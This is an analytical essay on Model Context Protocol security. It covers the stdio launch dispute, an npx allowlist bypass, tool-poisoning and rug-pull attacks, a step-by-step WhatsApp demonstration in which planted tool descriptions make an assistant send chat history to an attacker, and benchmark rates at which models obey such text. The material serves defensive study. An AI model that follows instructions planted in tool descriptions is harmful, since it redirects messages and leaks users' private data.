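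CVE numbers also miss some of the worst cases, because they identify software flaws, and a deliberately malicious program isn't a flaw in that sense. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE for the email theft, though a separate catalog of malicious packages records it, as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Chainstack found no sign that its attacker had exploited a software vulnerability. A count of CVEs would therefore include the mcp-remote demonstration, with its score of 9.6, but omit the stolen emails and the Chainstack break-in.

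The counts are still some evidence of danger, because the flaws are real and a program with more users gives attackers more targets as well as attracting more researchers. Separating the two effects would require a rate, such as confirmed attacks per thousand servers in use, but there is no reliable figure for servers in use, and many attacks never become public. The private equity firm, for example, never disclosed its exposure.

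## The dispute over launching local servers

The maintainers added rules to address most of the known weaknesses in MCP's logins, but they have declined to do the same for a weakness in how clients start local servers. In April 2026, OX Security called the local server weakness a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. Anthropic replied that the behavior was expected.

A client starts a local server by running a command and arguments given in its configuration, such as "python" and the name of the file that contains the weather server. Cantina, another security company, reproduced the code in the official Python and TypeScript SDKs that passes this command to the operating system. The program runs with the client's access to files and passwords. The client detects that a program isn't an MCP server only when it tries to communicate with it. It then reports an error, but the program has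 already run.

On a personal computer, launching a server from a configured command gives nobody new powers, because whoever wrote the configuration could have run the command directly. It becomes dangerous when an outsider can write the configuration. For example, a company might run an AI application on its own machines and let visitors add MCP servers through a web page. A visitor could then enter any command, and the company's machine would run it. Or a coding assistant that can edit files might read a malicious web page and add an entry to its own configuration.

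### What OX counted and what it estimated

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* mixes several kinds of number.

| Figure | What it refers to | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 disclosures | Reports that OX sent to affected projects | Count |
| Ten listed vulnerabilities | Flaws in named products | Count |
| Six live platforms | Services in use on which OX ran commands | Count |
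| About 7,000 public servers | Servers that OX found on the internet | Count |
| 150 million downloads | Downloads of several software packages | Sum of counts, with overlap |
| Up to 200,000 instances | All vulnerable installations | Extrapolation |

The six platforms are the best evidence, because OX Security, in its own tests, ran commands on services with paying customers. One was Letta AI, which hosts AI agents. Its web page offered only remote MCP servers, but OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the service behind the page still accepted a local one.

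Of the ten listed vulnerabilities, three had a fix when OX published, one had a warning added to the product, and OX marked the other six only as reported. Two products share a catalog number in the list. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives them separate numbers and adds numbered flaws in two more products, for a total of twelve. It also describes flaws without catalog numbers in five other products, including Letta AI.

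The download figure is a poor measure of danger. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, breaks the figure down into 73 million downloads of the official Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP software. FastMCP depends on the official SDK, so one installation can count twice. A private assistant on one laptop also counts the same as a public service that accepts commands from strangers.

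The figure of 200,000 is weaker still. OX used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 7,374 servers, then multiplied that number by about 27. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the larger number is an extrapolation but not how OX chose the multiplier. The article later states that OX "documented 200,000 servers". Even the smaller number needs care, since a search can show that a machine is reachable but not what other protections its owner has added.

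Some of those machines probably had no such protection. OX found more than 915 public copies of LangFlow, IBM's tool for building AI workflows. Its makers designed it for local use, but anyone who could reach a copy could obtain a session token without logging in and then add a local server.

### Why Anthropic declined to change it

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. MCP had moved to the Linux Foundation the month before, but Anthropic still maintained the SDKs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX adds that Anthropic made developers responsible for sanitizing input, which means checking it and removing anything dangerous. VentureBeat points out that this account comes from OX, and that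 the only word Anthropic has said on the record is "expected".

Other companies gave OX similar answers. LangChain, whose software connects AI applications to tools, said that application authors must check input from sources they don't trust. The makers of the code editor Cursor replied that a user has to accept any change to the MCP configuration.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* also sets out the maintainers' position. It states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not restrict what the server can reach. Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges has to enforce those limits separately.

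This is a fair description of a server that the machine's owner has chosen to run, but it doesn't settle OX's cases, in which a visitor supplied the command and the owner chose nothing. The two sides disagree about the trust boundary, the line between input that a program may rely on and input that it must check. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reasons that anyone who can write the configuration is by definition allowed to run commands on that machine. OX argues that the SDKs shouldn't assume this, because so many applications let outsiders write the configuration.

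The best defense of Anthropic's position came from Hirschberg, chief technology officer of ARMO, a competitor of OX that sells software for detecting attacks on running systems. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026), Hirschberg accepted that the flaws in individual products were real but argued that OX had described an ordinary feature of developer tools. Jupyter, the notebook program that many data scientists use, has run commands from a configuration file without checking them since about 2015. Some project folders can run a command as soon as a developer opens them in Visual Studio Code. By comparison, Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each MCP server and then a restart.

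Hirschberg's most useful example is Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git runs small scripts called hooks from a particular folder, and people don't generally consider that a vulnerability. In 2024 researchers did report a serious vulnerability, but the flaw was that a malicious project could put its own file in that folder. By this reasoning, the fault lies with LangFlow for letting strangers add servers, not with MCP for starting the servers it is told to start.

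One weakness of the comparison is that most of Hirschberg's examples run on a developer's own computer, while the platforms OX tested serve the public. Another is that a familiar design can still do great harm. npm packages can run a command when someone installs them, and in late 2025 a worm used this to spread through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg himself notes that pnpm, a rival installer, now has stronger controls on such commands, so developers of a comparable tool did eventually tighten this kind of default.

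### What the proposed fixes would have stopped

OX proposed that the SDKs run only programs on an approved list, or allowlist. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) describes a version of this proposal that would refuse high-risk programs, such as command shells and tools that delete files. That is a blocklist, since it permits every program it doesn't name. Either list would have stopped the crudest attacks on LangFlow and similar products.

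But developers write many MCP servers in Python or JavaScript, so a usable allowlist must include the programs that run those languages, and those programs will run any code they receive. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, already permitted only certain programs and stripped special characters from the input. OX got around both measures in one step by running a forbidden command through npx, a permitted program that normally downloads and runs JavaScript packages. An allowlist in another product, Upsonic, failed in the same way.

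OX took this as proof that developers can't solve the problem one product at a time. That conclusion is reasonable, but the bypass also weakens OX's own proposal, because the same list inside the SDK could be bypassed in the same way. Removing npx from the list would not be enough, because the two products also allowed the npm command, which can run other programs in a similar way. Removing both would stop many ordinary servers from starting, and an attacker could still put malicious code inside a working MCP server and start it with an allowed program.

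OX's other main proposal, launching only from manifests, would have done more. The application would run only named entries from a fixed file, as bdtechtalks explains in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A visitor would choose "weather", for example, and the application would look up the command, so the visitor could never supply their own command. This would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow, Letta AI and Flowise, as long as each company controlled its own file. Cantina recommends much the same arrangement to companies that use MCP.

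Manifests would help less against the attack on Windsurf, an AI code editor. OX used a malicious web page to make Windsurf's assistant add a server to its own configuration, and Windsurf started the server without asking the user. The attack would still work if the assistant could also edit the manifest. Hirschberg prefers the method used by direnv, a small developer tool that ties the user's approval to the exact contents of a file and asks again after any edit. This would have interrupted the Windsurf attack, though a hurried user might still have approved the change.

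A manifest also cannot show whether an approved server is honest. Users chose to install postmark-mcp, the program that secretly copied their emails. OX submitted a harmless test entry to eleven MCP marketplaces, and nine published it without a security review. OX therefore also asked marketplaces to require a signed statement from each server's developer.

How much work manifests would add depends on who uses them. On a desktop, the configuration file already lists named servers that the owner has approved, so little would change. The rule would mostly affect hosted products that let customers connect any local server. The companies running those products would have to review each server first or run customers' servers in a sandbox. A developer testing a new server would also have to register it before starting it.

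In a more modest proposal, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, also told bdtechtalks that the SDKs could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers allow them with a plainly named setting. Every current use would remain possible, but existing applications couldn't start local servers until their developers added the setting. The change wouldn't have protected a product like LangFlow if its developers had turned the setting on without considering who could reach the product. It might have helped Letta AI, whose web page didn't offer local servers, because leaving the setting off would have closed the hidden route to starting them.

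### What changed after the report

Anthropic made its one known change before OX published. Nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic revised the project's security notes to recommend using stdio adapters "with caution". OX's researchers told VentureBeat that this "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called the revision a meaningful step but said that guidance is no substitute for a control built into the software. As of 1 May 2026, VentureBeat reported no change to the protocol or to the SDKs' defaults.

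The official advice has barely changed since then. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, updated for July 2026, has nearly the same section on local servers as the version published with the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Both versions recommend running local servers in a sandbox, and neither mentions an allowlist, a manifest or an opt-in setting. The current page still describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". The official work closest to OX's proposals is in the project's Security Interest Group, whose remit includes ways to verify a server's identity before a client uses it.

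Both versions also contain a firm consent rule that predates OX's research. Delimarsky (2025) proposed it in July 2025 in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, because some applications let users install a local server with one click, which a malicious link could exploit to run commands without the user seeing them. These applications must now show the exact, complete command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. Delimarsky acknowledged that users might still approve a malicious command.

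The rule suits one-click installation, but it misses most of what OX found. When a stranger adds a server to someone else's LangFlow, the attacker would be the one clicking "approve". The rule also doesn't clearly cover an assistant that edits a configuration file. Most of the coding assistants OX tested did ask the user before such an edit, but OX found that users could approve it without knowing what it would do.

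### Late security or a different trust boundary

The dispute over launching local servers is mainly about where the trust boundary lies. A protection can't have come late if the maintainers never agreed that it was needed. They did know about the danger. The launch specification instructed implementers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, and Cantina quotes the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026, two weeks before OX published.

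Anthropic has the better argument about where the main check belongs. The SDK cannot tell whether a command came from the machine's owner or a stranger, because the text is identical either way. The company running the application can, because it decides who may add a server. By the same reasoning, developers of coding assistants, including Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, are responsible for what their assistants can edit.

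OX is more persuasive about the lack of a warning in the SDKs. The Hacker News (2026) lists five flaws with the same root cause that other researchers had reported separately. The one in the MCP Inspector is a doubtful example, because its developers fixed it by checking who was calling and did not change how it launched commands. Even so, when this many teams make the same mistake, the design probably makes it easy to make. An opt-in setting would have made developers consider who could supply the command. It would have disrupted very little in November 2024, when hardly any software used the SDKs, so the complaint about timing is fair on this narrower point.

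## Poisoned tool descriptions and the limits of a protocol fix

A malicious MCP server can do harm without running harmful code, because the model reads the tool descriptions from all connected servers together and nothing limits a description's effect to its own tool. If a calculator tool's description includes a rule about sending email, the model may follow that rule when it uses an email tool from a different server.

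Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named this attack tool poisoning in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). They classed it as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions come from material the model reads rather than from the user. In one of their tests, a tool for adding two numbers carried an instruction to send all email to the attacker. The code editor Cursor was connected to both this tool and a trusted mail server. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, the model used the trusted server's tool but entered the attacker's address.

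### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an attacker could get past the user's approval as well. The demonstration worked as follows:

1. The user connects an assistant to a genuine WhatsApp server and to the attacker's server, which offers a "fact of the day". The tool's description is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The second time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a new description. This one claims that WhatsApp messages must go through a proxy number and must include the user's earlier chats. The application doesn't tell the user that anything has changed.
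3. The user asks the assistant to send a message. The model replaces the recipient with the attacker's number and adds any chat history it has already loaded.
4. The application asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", followed by enough blank space to push the stolen chats out of view.
5. The user approves, and the genuine WhatsApp server sends the message.

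The researchers call the switch in step 2 a rug pull. The attack works even if the model never calls the fact tool, because the model only has to read the tool's description. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer therefore ruled out isolating or sandboxing the malicious server as a remedy. The server's program only returned a sentence about an early computer virus, which a sandbox would not block.

On 9 April they added a version of the attack with no malicious server, in which a stranger's WhatsApp message contained the instructions. They had to adapt the text to its new position and found the attack slightly harder, but it still leaked the user's contacts. Removing every malicious server would therefore leave the model exposed to hostile text delivered by legitimate ones.

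### Why OAuth does not help

Suppose both servers were remote and followed every authorization rule in the July 2026 revision. The user would log in to each, and the client would hold a separate token for each. Resource indicators would stop the attacker's server from using the WhatsApp token, but the attack works without that token. The issuer check would pass because the user logged in through the right services. Asking for permissions in steps wouldn't help, since the user did want the assistant to send a message.

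The WhatsApp server would then receive a valid request from a client that the user had authorized. The server couldn't detect that the recipient's number came from another server's tool description. The request would pass the OAuth check, which establishes whether this client may send messages for this user.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization can keep out servers that an employer hasn't approved, but an approved server can still change its descriptions later.

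### How often models obey

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions, *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless request with a poisoned tool. They recorded which tools the model chose to call. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, the worst performer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

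The most effective attacks kept the user's request but changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Across four sizes of the Qwen3 model, attacks succeeded on average about 45% of the time with reasoning mode on and 15% with it off. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to fool because they follow instructions better.

Later results complicate that conclusion. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks, running each model in up to 12 setups. Eleven of the setups used frameworks (code libraries for building agents), and one connected directly to OpenAI's programming interface. Each agent had a harmless task and access to a planted secret. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed runs, but the rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%.

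| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Resistance apparently depends on how a company trains its models and doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

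The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 255 of the 2,113 runs counted as successes, or about 3% of all completed runs. That figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the model called a tool on the malicious server itself. The test only recorded these calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever they contained.

Even 0.4% falls short of the guarantee that a working login check gives. The 45 attacks drew on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. The attacks were also fixed, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text to a particular model might do better. Recognizing an attack did not always prevent it, either. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten runs, and in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection but still followed it.

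### Whether the application makes a difference

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven host applications in November 2025. Their four poisoned tools tried to read secret files, log the user's activity, create a disguised link, and download and run a script. Of the 28 pairings of application and tool, they rated 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor failed all four tests, and the coding assistant Cline failed the script test. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions automatically, and the other two did some automatic checking.

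Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their design can't establish this, because Cursor ran with its default mix of models while most of the others ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the safe ratings also had little to do with checking descriptions. The model's refusals were Claude Desktop's main protection, and two programs passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that they couldn't create a link.

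Shaikh and Montaruli separated the two factors better by running the same models through different frameworks. Nine of their 12 setups had overall rates between 23% and 26%, although a given model's rate typically varied by about ten percentage points across them. None of the frameworks inspected descriptions for hostile text. Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

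These tests don't show how secure a finished application can be, since a framework has no confirmation dialog unless a developer adds one. *MCPSecBench* (2025) found that server-side attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time on each of the three platforms it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. But it covers 17 kinds of attack, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those for tool poisoning alone.

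### How common poisoned descriptions are

Laboratory success rates don't show how often anyone tries the attack. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found no poisoned descriptions. The scanner looked for known patterns, such as orders to hide something from the user, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It also read only public code, and an attacker can keep a remote server's code private.

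Other scanners have produced different results. According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan warns that published rates may differ because researchers tune their scanners differently. Most known thefts have used simpler methods. The postmark-mcp program, for example, copied emails through its own code, without manipulating a model.

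Rug pulls are harder to count. The registry keeps old versions of each server's listing, but the listings don't include tool descriptions, so they can't be used to check whether one has changed. Kraishan looked instead at the details the listings do include. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their general description, address or similar details while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases the web address had moved to a different host, which would look the same to a user whether the owner had changed providers or an attacker had taken over.

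Most of these changes are probably routine, but they suggest how many warnings users might see if applications asked for approval after every change. Users who get a warning each time a developer corrects a sentence will soon stop reading the warnings.

### What a protocol can supply

A protocol can't make a model ignore planted text, but it can help the software around the model detect a change, identify a server or block an action. The table applies the main proposals to the first WhatsApp attack.

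| Measure | Effect on the attack | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tool annotations | None: the fact tool really was read-only | In MCP since March 2025, as hints |
| Fingerprints of approved descriptions | Would reveal the change | Left to hosts and gateways |
| Signed descriptions and verified server identity | Would show who supplied the new text | Proposed |
| Trust and sensitivity labels | Could mark the chats as private | Draft as of July 2026 |
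| Full display of each tool call | Would show the stolen chats | Left to hosts |
| A model that never obeys planted text | Would stop it | No known method |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text, and any edit to the text changes it. The host would store the hash of each description the user approves, recompute it at the next start and ask for approval again if it had changed. Invariant Labs recommended this in its first article on tool poisoning. The check would have exposed the rug pull, but it would not detect a description that is malicious from the start.

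Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of protection against rug pulls to the maintainers of MCP's SDK, who declined to change it. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but a malicious server can stay silent. The maintainers replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that the notification offers no protection, but a host can detect changes without it by comparing fingerprints of the tools.

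Other developers also left validation to someone else. LangChain answered that its library should pass on what a server provides and was the wrong place for validation. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The four organizations rejected all five reports that Shaikh and Montaruli sent them, though the makers of the Haystack framework promised clearer documentation.

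Companies can add the check in a gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers. Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) includes a way to detect changed tool definitions. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's security guidance also recommends a registry that locks approved definitions. These measures protect organizations that install them, but they probably protect few people who use an assistant at home.

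Signatures would let a host confirm who wrote a description and that nobody had altered it in transit. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed signed messages, verified identities and protection for tool definitions. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was due to expire in September 2026. A signature can't show that the text is harmless, because the owner of the fact-of-the-day server could have signed both descriptions.

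Scanners can also check for suspicious wording, but Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks. It missed instructions written in another language, phrased as company policy or placed outside the description. It also flagged nine of 125 genuine descriptions, often because they contained reasonable instructions to use a different tool.

### Hints and labels

Tool annotations, such as the read-only label, are the closest thing to a protocol fix that MCP has shipped. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) described the resulting compromise in March 2026: every annotation is a hint, and a client must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume the tool can destroy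 data and reach outside systems.

The maintainers acknowledged that labels are easy to falsify and don't make a model resist prompt injection. They recommended network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee. They also pointed out that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session, so a label on one tool can't fully describe its risk. For example, an email search tool is much riskier when the session also includes a tool that can post to the internet.

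Five proposals for new annotations were open at that point. The most developed was Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), which people at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. An early summary of it, in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, describes labels that would mark data passing through tool calls as private, sensitive, possibly malicious or from an outside source. The labels would stay with the data for the rest of the session.

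Such labels would be most useful when an honest server delivers hostile text. In the second WhatsApp attack, the honest server could have labeled the stranger's message as outside content, and the host could then have restricted what the assistant sent. Labels might even have helped in the first attack, because the stolen chats also came from the honest server. But a host that blocked all sending of private data would also stop a user from deliberately quoting one chat in another. The Model Context Protocol project still listed the proposal as a draft in July 2026.

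The project's Security Interest Group covers both server identity and changes made to tools after approval. Its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, leaves open whether a changed tool should count as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. The group assesses such questions and passes them to the teams that write the rules, so an issue on its agenda is not yet a requirement.

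Hosts can already go further than any of these proposals. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked definitions to analyze both tool poisoning and the attack that redirects email. In its simplified model, an agent with no outside monitor is insecure against both. A fence, meaning a rule outside the model that withdraws tools once the agent has read untrusted text, can block the redirected email whatever the model decides. But tool descriptions are also untrusted text, and the model reads them first, so the fence withdraws tools as soon as the session starts. In the paper's example, the agent is left with one tool, for sending mail to the intended recipient. This is secure but too limited for most people who would connect five servers.

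### Late, unsolved or out of scope

No model yet reliably ignores planted text, so it would be unfair to call that protection late. The best results since MCP's launch have come from model training, which a protocol doesn't control.

The need for renewed approval after a change, by contrast, was foreseeable. Invariant Labs pointed out that package libraries such as PyPI already had the same problem with software that turns malicious after people have come to trust it. The method is simple and wouldn't break existing servers, because only the host has to implement it. Twenty months after Invariant Labs recommended it, MCP still doesn't require it. By the test of wide adoption, this protection is already late, whichever starting date one chooses.

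The maintainers' best reply is that the check belongs to the host. The host should run the check, but the MCP specification could still require hosts to show a changed description. It already gives them similar duties, such as the consent rule for one-click installation.

Trust labels and server identity fall in between. Signing software was routine long before MCP, but signatures are useful only if hosts agree on whose to accept. Labels need a shared vocabulary and hosts that act on them. In March 2026 the maintainers were still asking what a client would do differently with each proposed label. The defenders' policy of waiting for practical experience is reasonable for both, but much less convincing for renewed approval, where the host only has to compare two pieces of text.

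## Whether servers in use adopted the later rules

A new rule protects only the servers and clients whose developers implement it. Researchers have mostly measured whether remote servers require a login at all, which is simpler than checking whether they follow the later rules. In 2026, their estimates of the share without a login ranged from about a quarter to just over half, depending on where they looked and what they counted.

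### Scans for servers without a login

In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. According to Knostic's guide to the method, it searched Shodan with more than 100 filters and then sent each candidate server the opening MCP handshake. Goldberg reported in *Exposing the Unseen* that the team checked 119 of the servers by hand and all of them listed their tools without a login. That result was almost guaranteed, because the sample included only servers that answered the handshake without a login.

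Five months later, the risk-management company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025).

The most informative study is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University and Central South University. They used the search engines Shodan and FOFA to find 28,715 candidates, and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% relied on a fixed key or token.

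Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, ran four scans in July 2026 and reported that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Servers without OAuth may still require an API key. Anyone could call the tools on 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, in the only scan where Padilla counted such servers. Both figures exclude servers that returned an authentication error, which probably include many of the best protected.

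The newest figure comes from AllMCPs, a directory that regularly tests the servers it lists. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, reported that on 30 November 2026, 53% of the directory's 8,774 hosted servers returned their list of tools to a caller with no credentials. Another 34% required OAuth and 6% used API keys. Aleinikov's headline describes the open servers as having "zero auth", but the test did not establish this, because a server can show its list to anyone and still require a login to call a tool.

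| Date | Measured by | Where the servers came from | Sample | What "no authentication" meant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Goldberg | Shodan | 119 of 1,862 | Lists tools without a login | 100% |
| December 2025 | Bitsight, in SiliconANGLE | Public internet | About 1,000 | No authorization controls | Counted only open servers |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | Shodan and FOFA | 7,973 | Tools open to any caller | 40.55% |
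| July 2026 | Padilla | Eleven search engines, directories and code libraries | 414 | No OAuth, though a key may be required | 91.8% |
| July 2026 | Padilla | The same eleven | 464 | Tools callable with no credential | 23% |
| November 2026 | Aleinikov | AllMCPs directory | 8,774 | Lists tools without a login | 53% |

### Why the figures don't form a trend

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend because the samples are too different. Shodan finds machines that their owners may never have meant to publish, while a directory lists servers that people want others to find. Treating the figures as a trend would imply that security improved greatly by May 2026 and then either collapsed or kept improving in July, depending on which of Padilla's figures is used.

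The raw counts are also hard to compare. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reported 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably reflects its progress in finding servers. Some numbers may not be independent. Padilla reports 687 tools that can run system commands without access controls, and Censys had earlier reported exactly 687 services offering control of the underlying system.

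Automated risk scores differ even more. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, though the study concluded that their warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

An open server may also be intentional, since some, like Context7, only serve documentation. In a random sample of open servers, Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys found about 90 servers offering tools with names such as "run_command", but did not try to run the tools. It suspected that at least one alarming server elsewhere in its results was a decoy.

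Between a quarter and a half of reachable servers may have no login. Nobody knows how many of those servers need one, and the argument that security was added too late depends on that number.

### Keys in configuration files

Other studies measure how an MCP server logs in to the service behind it, such as a database or a search engine. People often quote these figures as if they showed who may call the server, which is a separate question.

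Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025) explained the underlying problem. MCP had just adopted OAuth, but many services that people wanted to connect did not support it. Users therefore had to give the server a long-lived API key, often by putting it in a configuration file.

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) tried to measure how MCP servers handle credentials. The study was done for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for AI agents, and used a language model to classify the README files of 5,205 GitHub projects. It found that 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% used fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. The model could not identify the credentials for another 26.4%. About 30% of the projects turned out not to be real MCP servers, so the sample is smaller than 5,205.

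Skverer also found that 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables. MCP's rules recommend this for local servers, so the figure is a poor measure of whether developers ignored the rules. Skverer's better point is that almost all of the first sample servers used simple, long-lived credentials, such as a GitHub token with broad access, and that thousands of developers had copied this pattern by the time the official examples improved.

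Some of those keys ended up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, confirmed that 2,117 were valid. Of these, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. The danger varies a lot by type, since a stolen key for a web search service may cost its owner money, while a connection string may expose a whole database.

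GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub that year, and the number found in MCP files was equal to less than 0.1% of that total. GitGuardian blamed popular setup guides that told users to put keys directly into these files. MCP's later login rules would not have prevented such leaks, because the user publishes the file and anyone can read the keys without logging in to the MCP server. Better examples at launch might have prevented some of them.

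### What is known about the newer rules

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well servers follow the rules once they adopt OAuth. They found 2,428 OAuth servers, of which 1,118 advertised Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). They could test 119 of these from start to finish, and every one had at least one flaw.

The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119, let anyone register a client with any return address and so trick a user into sending them an authorization code. The flaw comes mostly from dynamic client registration (DCR) itself. Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that DCR makes the authorization server decide whom to trust but gives it nothing to base the decision on. MCP recommended DCR before November 2025, so developers who followed its recommendation could easily end up with this flaw.

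The result for PKCE, the safeguard against stolen authorization codes, reflects worse on developers because MCP's login rules have included it since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers let a client leave it out or use a weaker form. Other OAuth systems have had similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of OAuth in general, in which the same kind of attack worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE, and 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

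The sample also leans toward weaker servers. It includes only those that offered DCR, and the team had to leave out 316 that companies had placed behind strict access controls. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore can't be applied to all OAuth servers.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether servers reject tokens issued for a different server, and they didn't count how many logins use Client ID Metadata Documents. The take-up of these two protections, which are among the main ones added after March 2025, is therefore largely unknown. A TypeScript SDK flaw disclosed in October 2026 is discouraging, because it left some developers without the token check when they thought they had it.

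Censys' figures on revisions don't show how many servers had adopted the later rules. In April 2026, 89.4% of the services it found replied with the March 2025 revision, and under 2% with either of the two later ones. At that time, a client opened a connection by proposing a revision, and the server replied with the same one if it supported it. Censys mistakenly believed that March 2025 was the current revision, so its scanner probably proposed that one. If so, the 89.4% shows only that most servers still accepted it. The 8.3% that replied with the launch revision are more informative, because they probably supported nothing newer, thirteen months after the first login framework came out.

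### Support from the companies that matter most

The official SDKs have kept up well with the protocol. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the July 2026 revision the day it came out, and the Rust SDK had a test version, according to the Model Context Protocol release post. AWS announced support in its platform for running agents, and Cloudflare announced support in its agent SDK. Anthropic announced the same day that it was bringing the revision to Claude.

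These announcements are mostly about the removal of sessions. A few companies, including Microsoft and Figma, also mentioned the extension for employers. None of the endorsements in the post mentions the issuer check or the move away from DCR. The endorsements show that large companies are willing to install new revisions quickly, but not that they have closed their old registration endpoints. An SDK release also doesn't change a running server until its developer installs the update and, in some cases, changes the code.

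A few large companies make the most popular hosts, so a handful of updates could still quickly protect most users with client-side rules, such as the use of resource indicators. Thousands of developers would have to act to apply server-side rules, although a few popular servers account for most measured installs. If those servers are well secured, the typical user relies on servers that are safer than most. The scans can't show whether this is true, because they count a hobby project and a major company's server equally.

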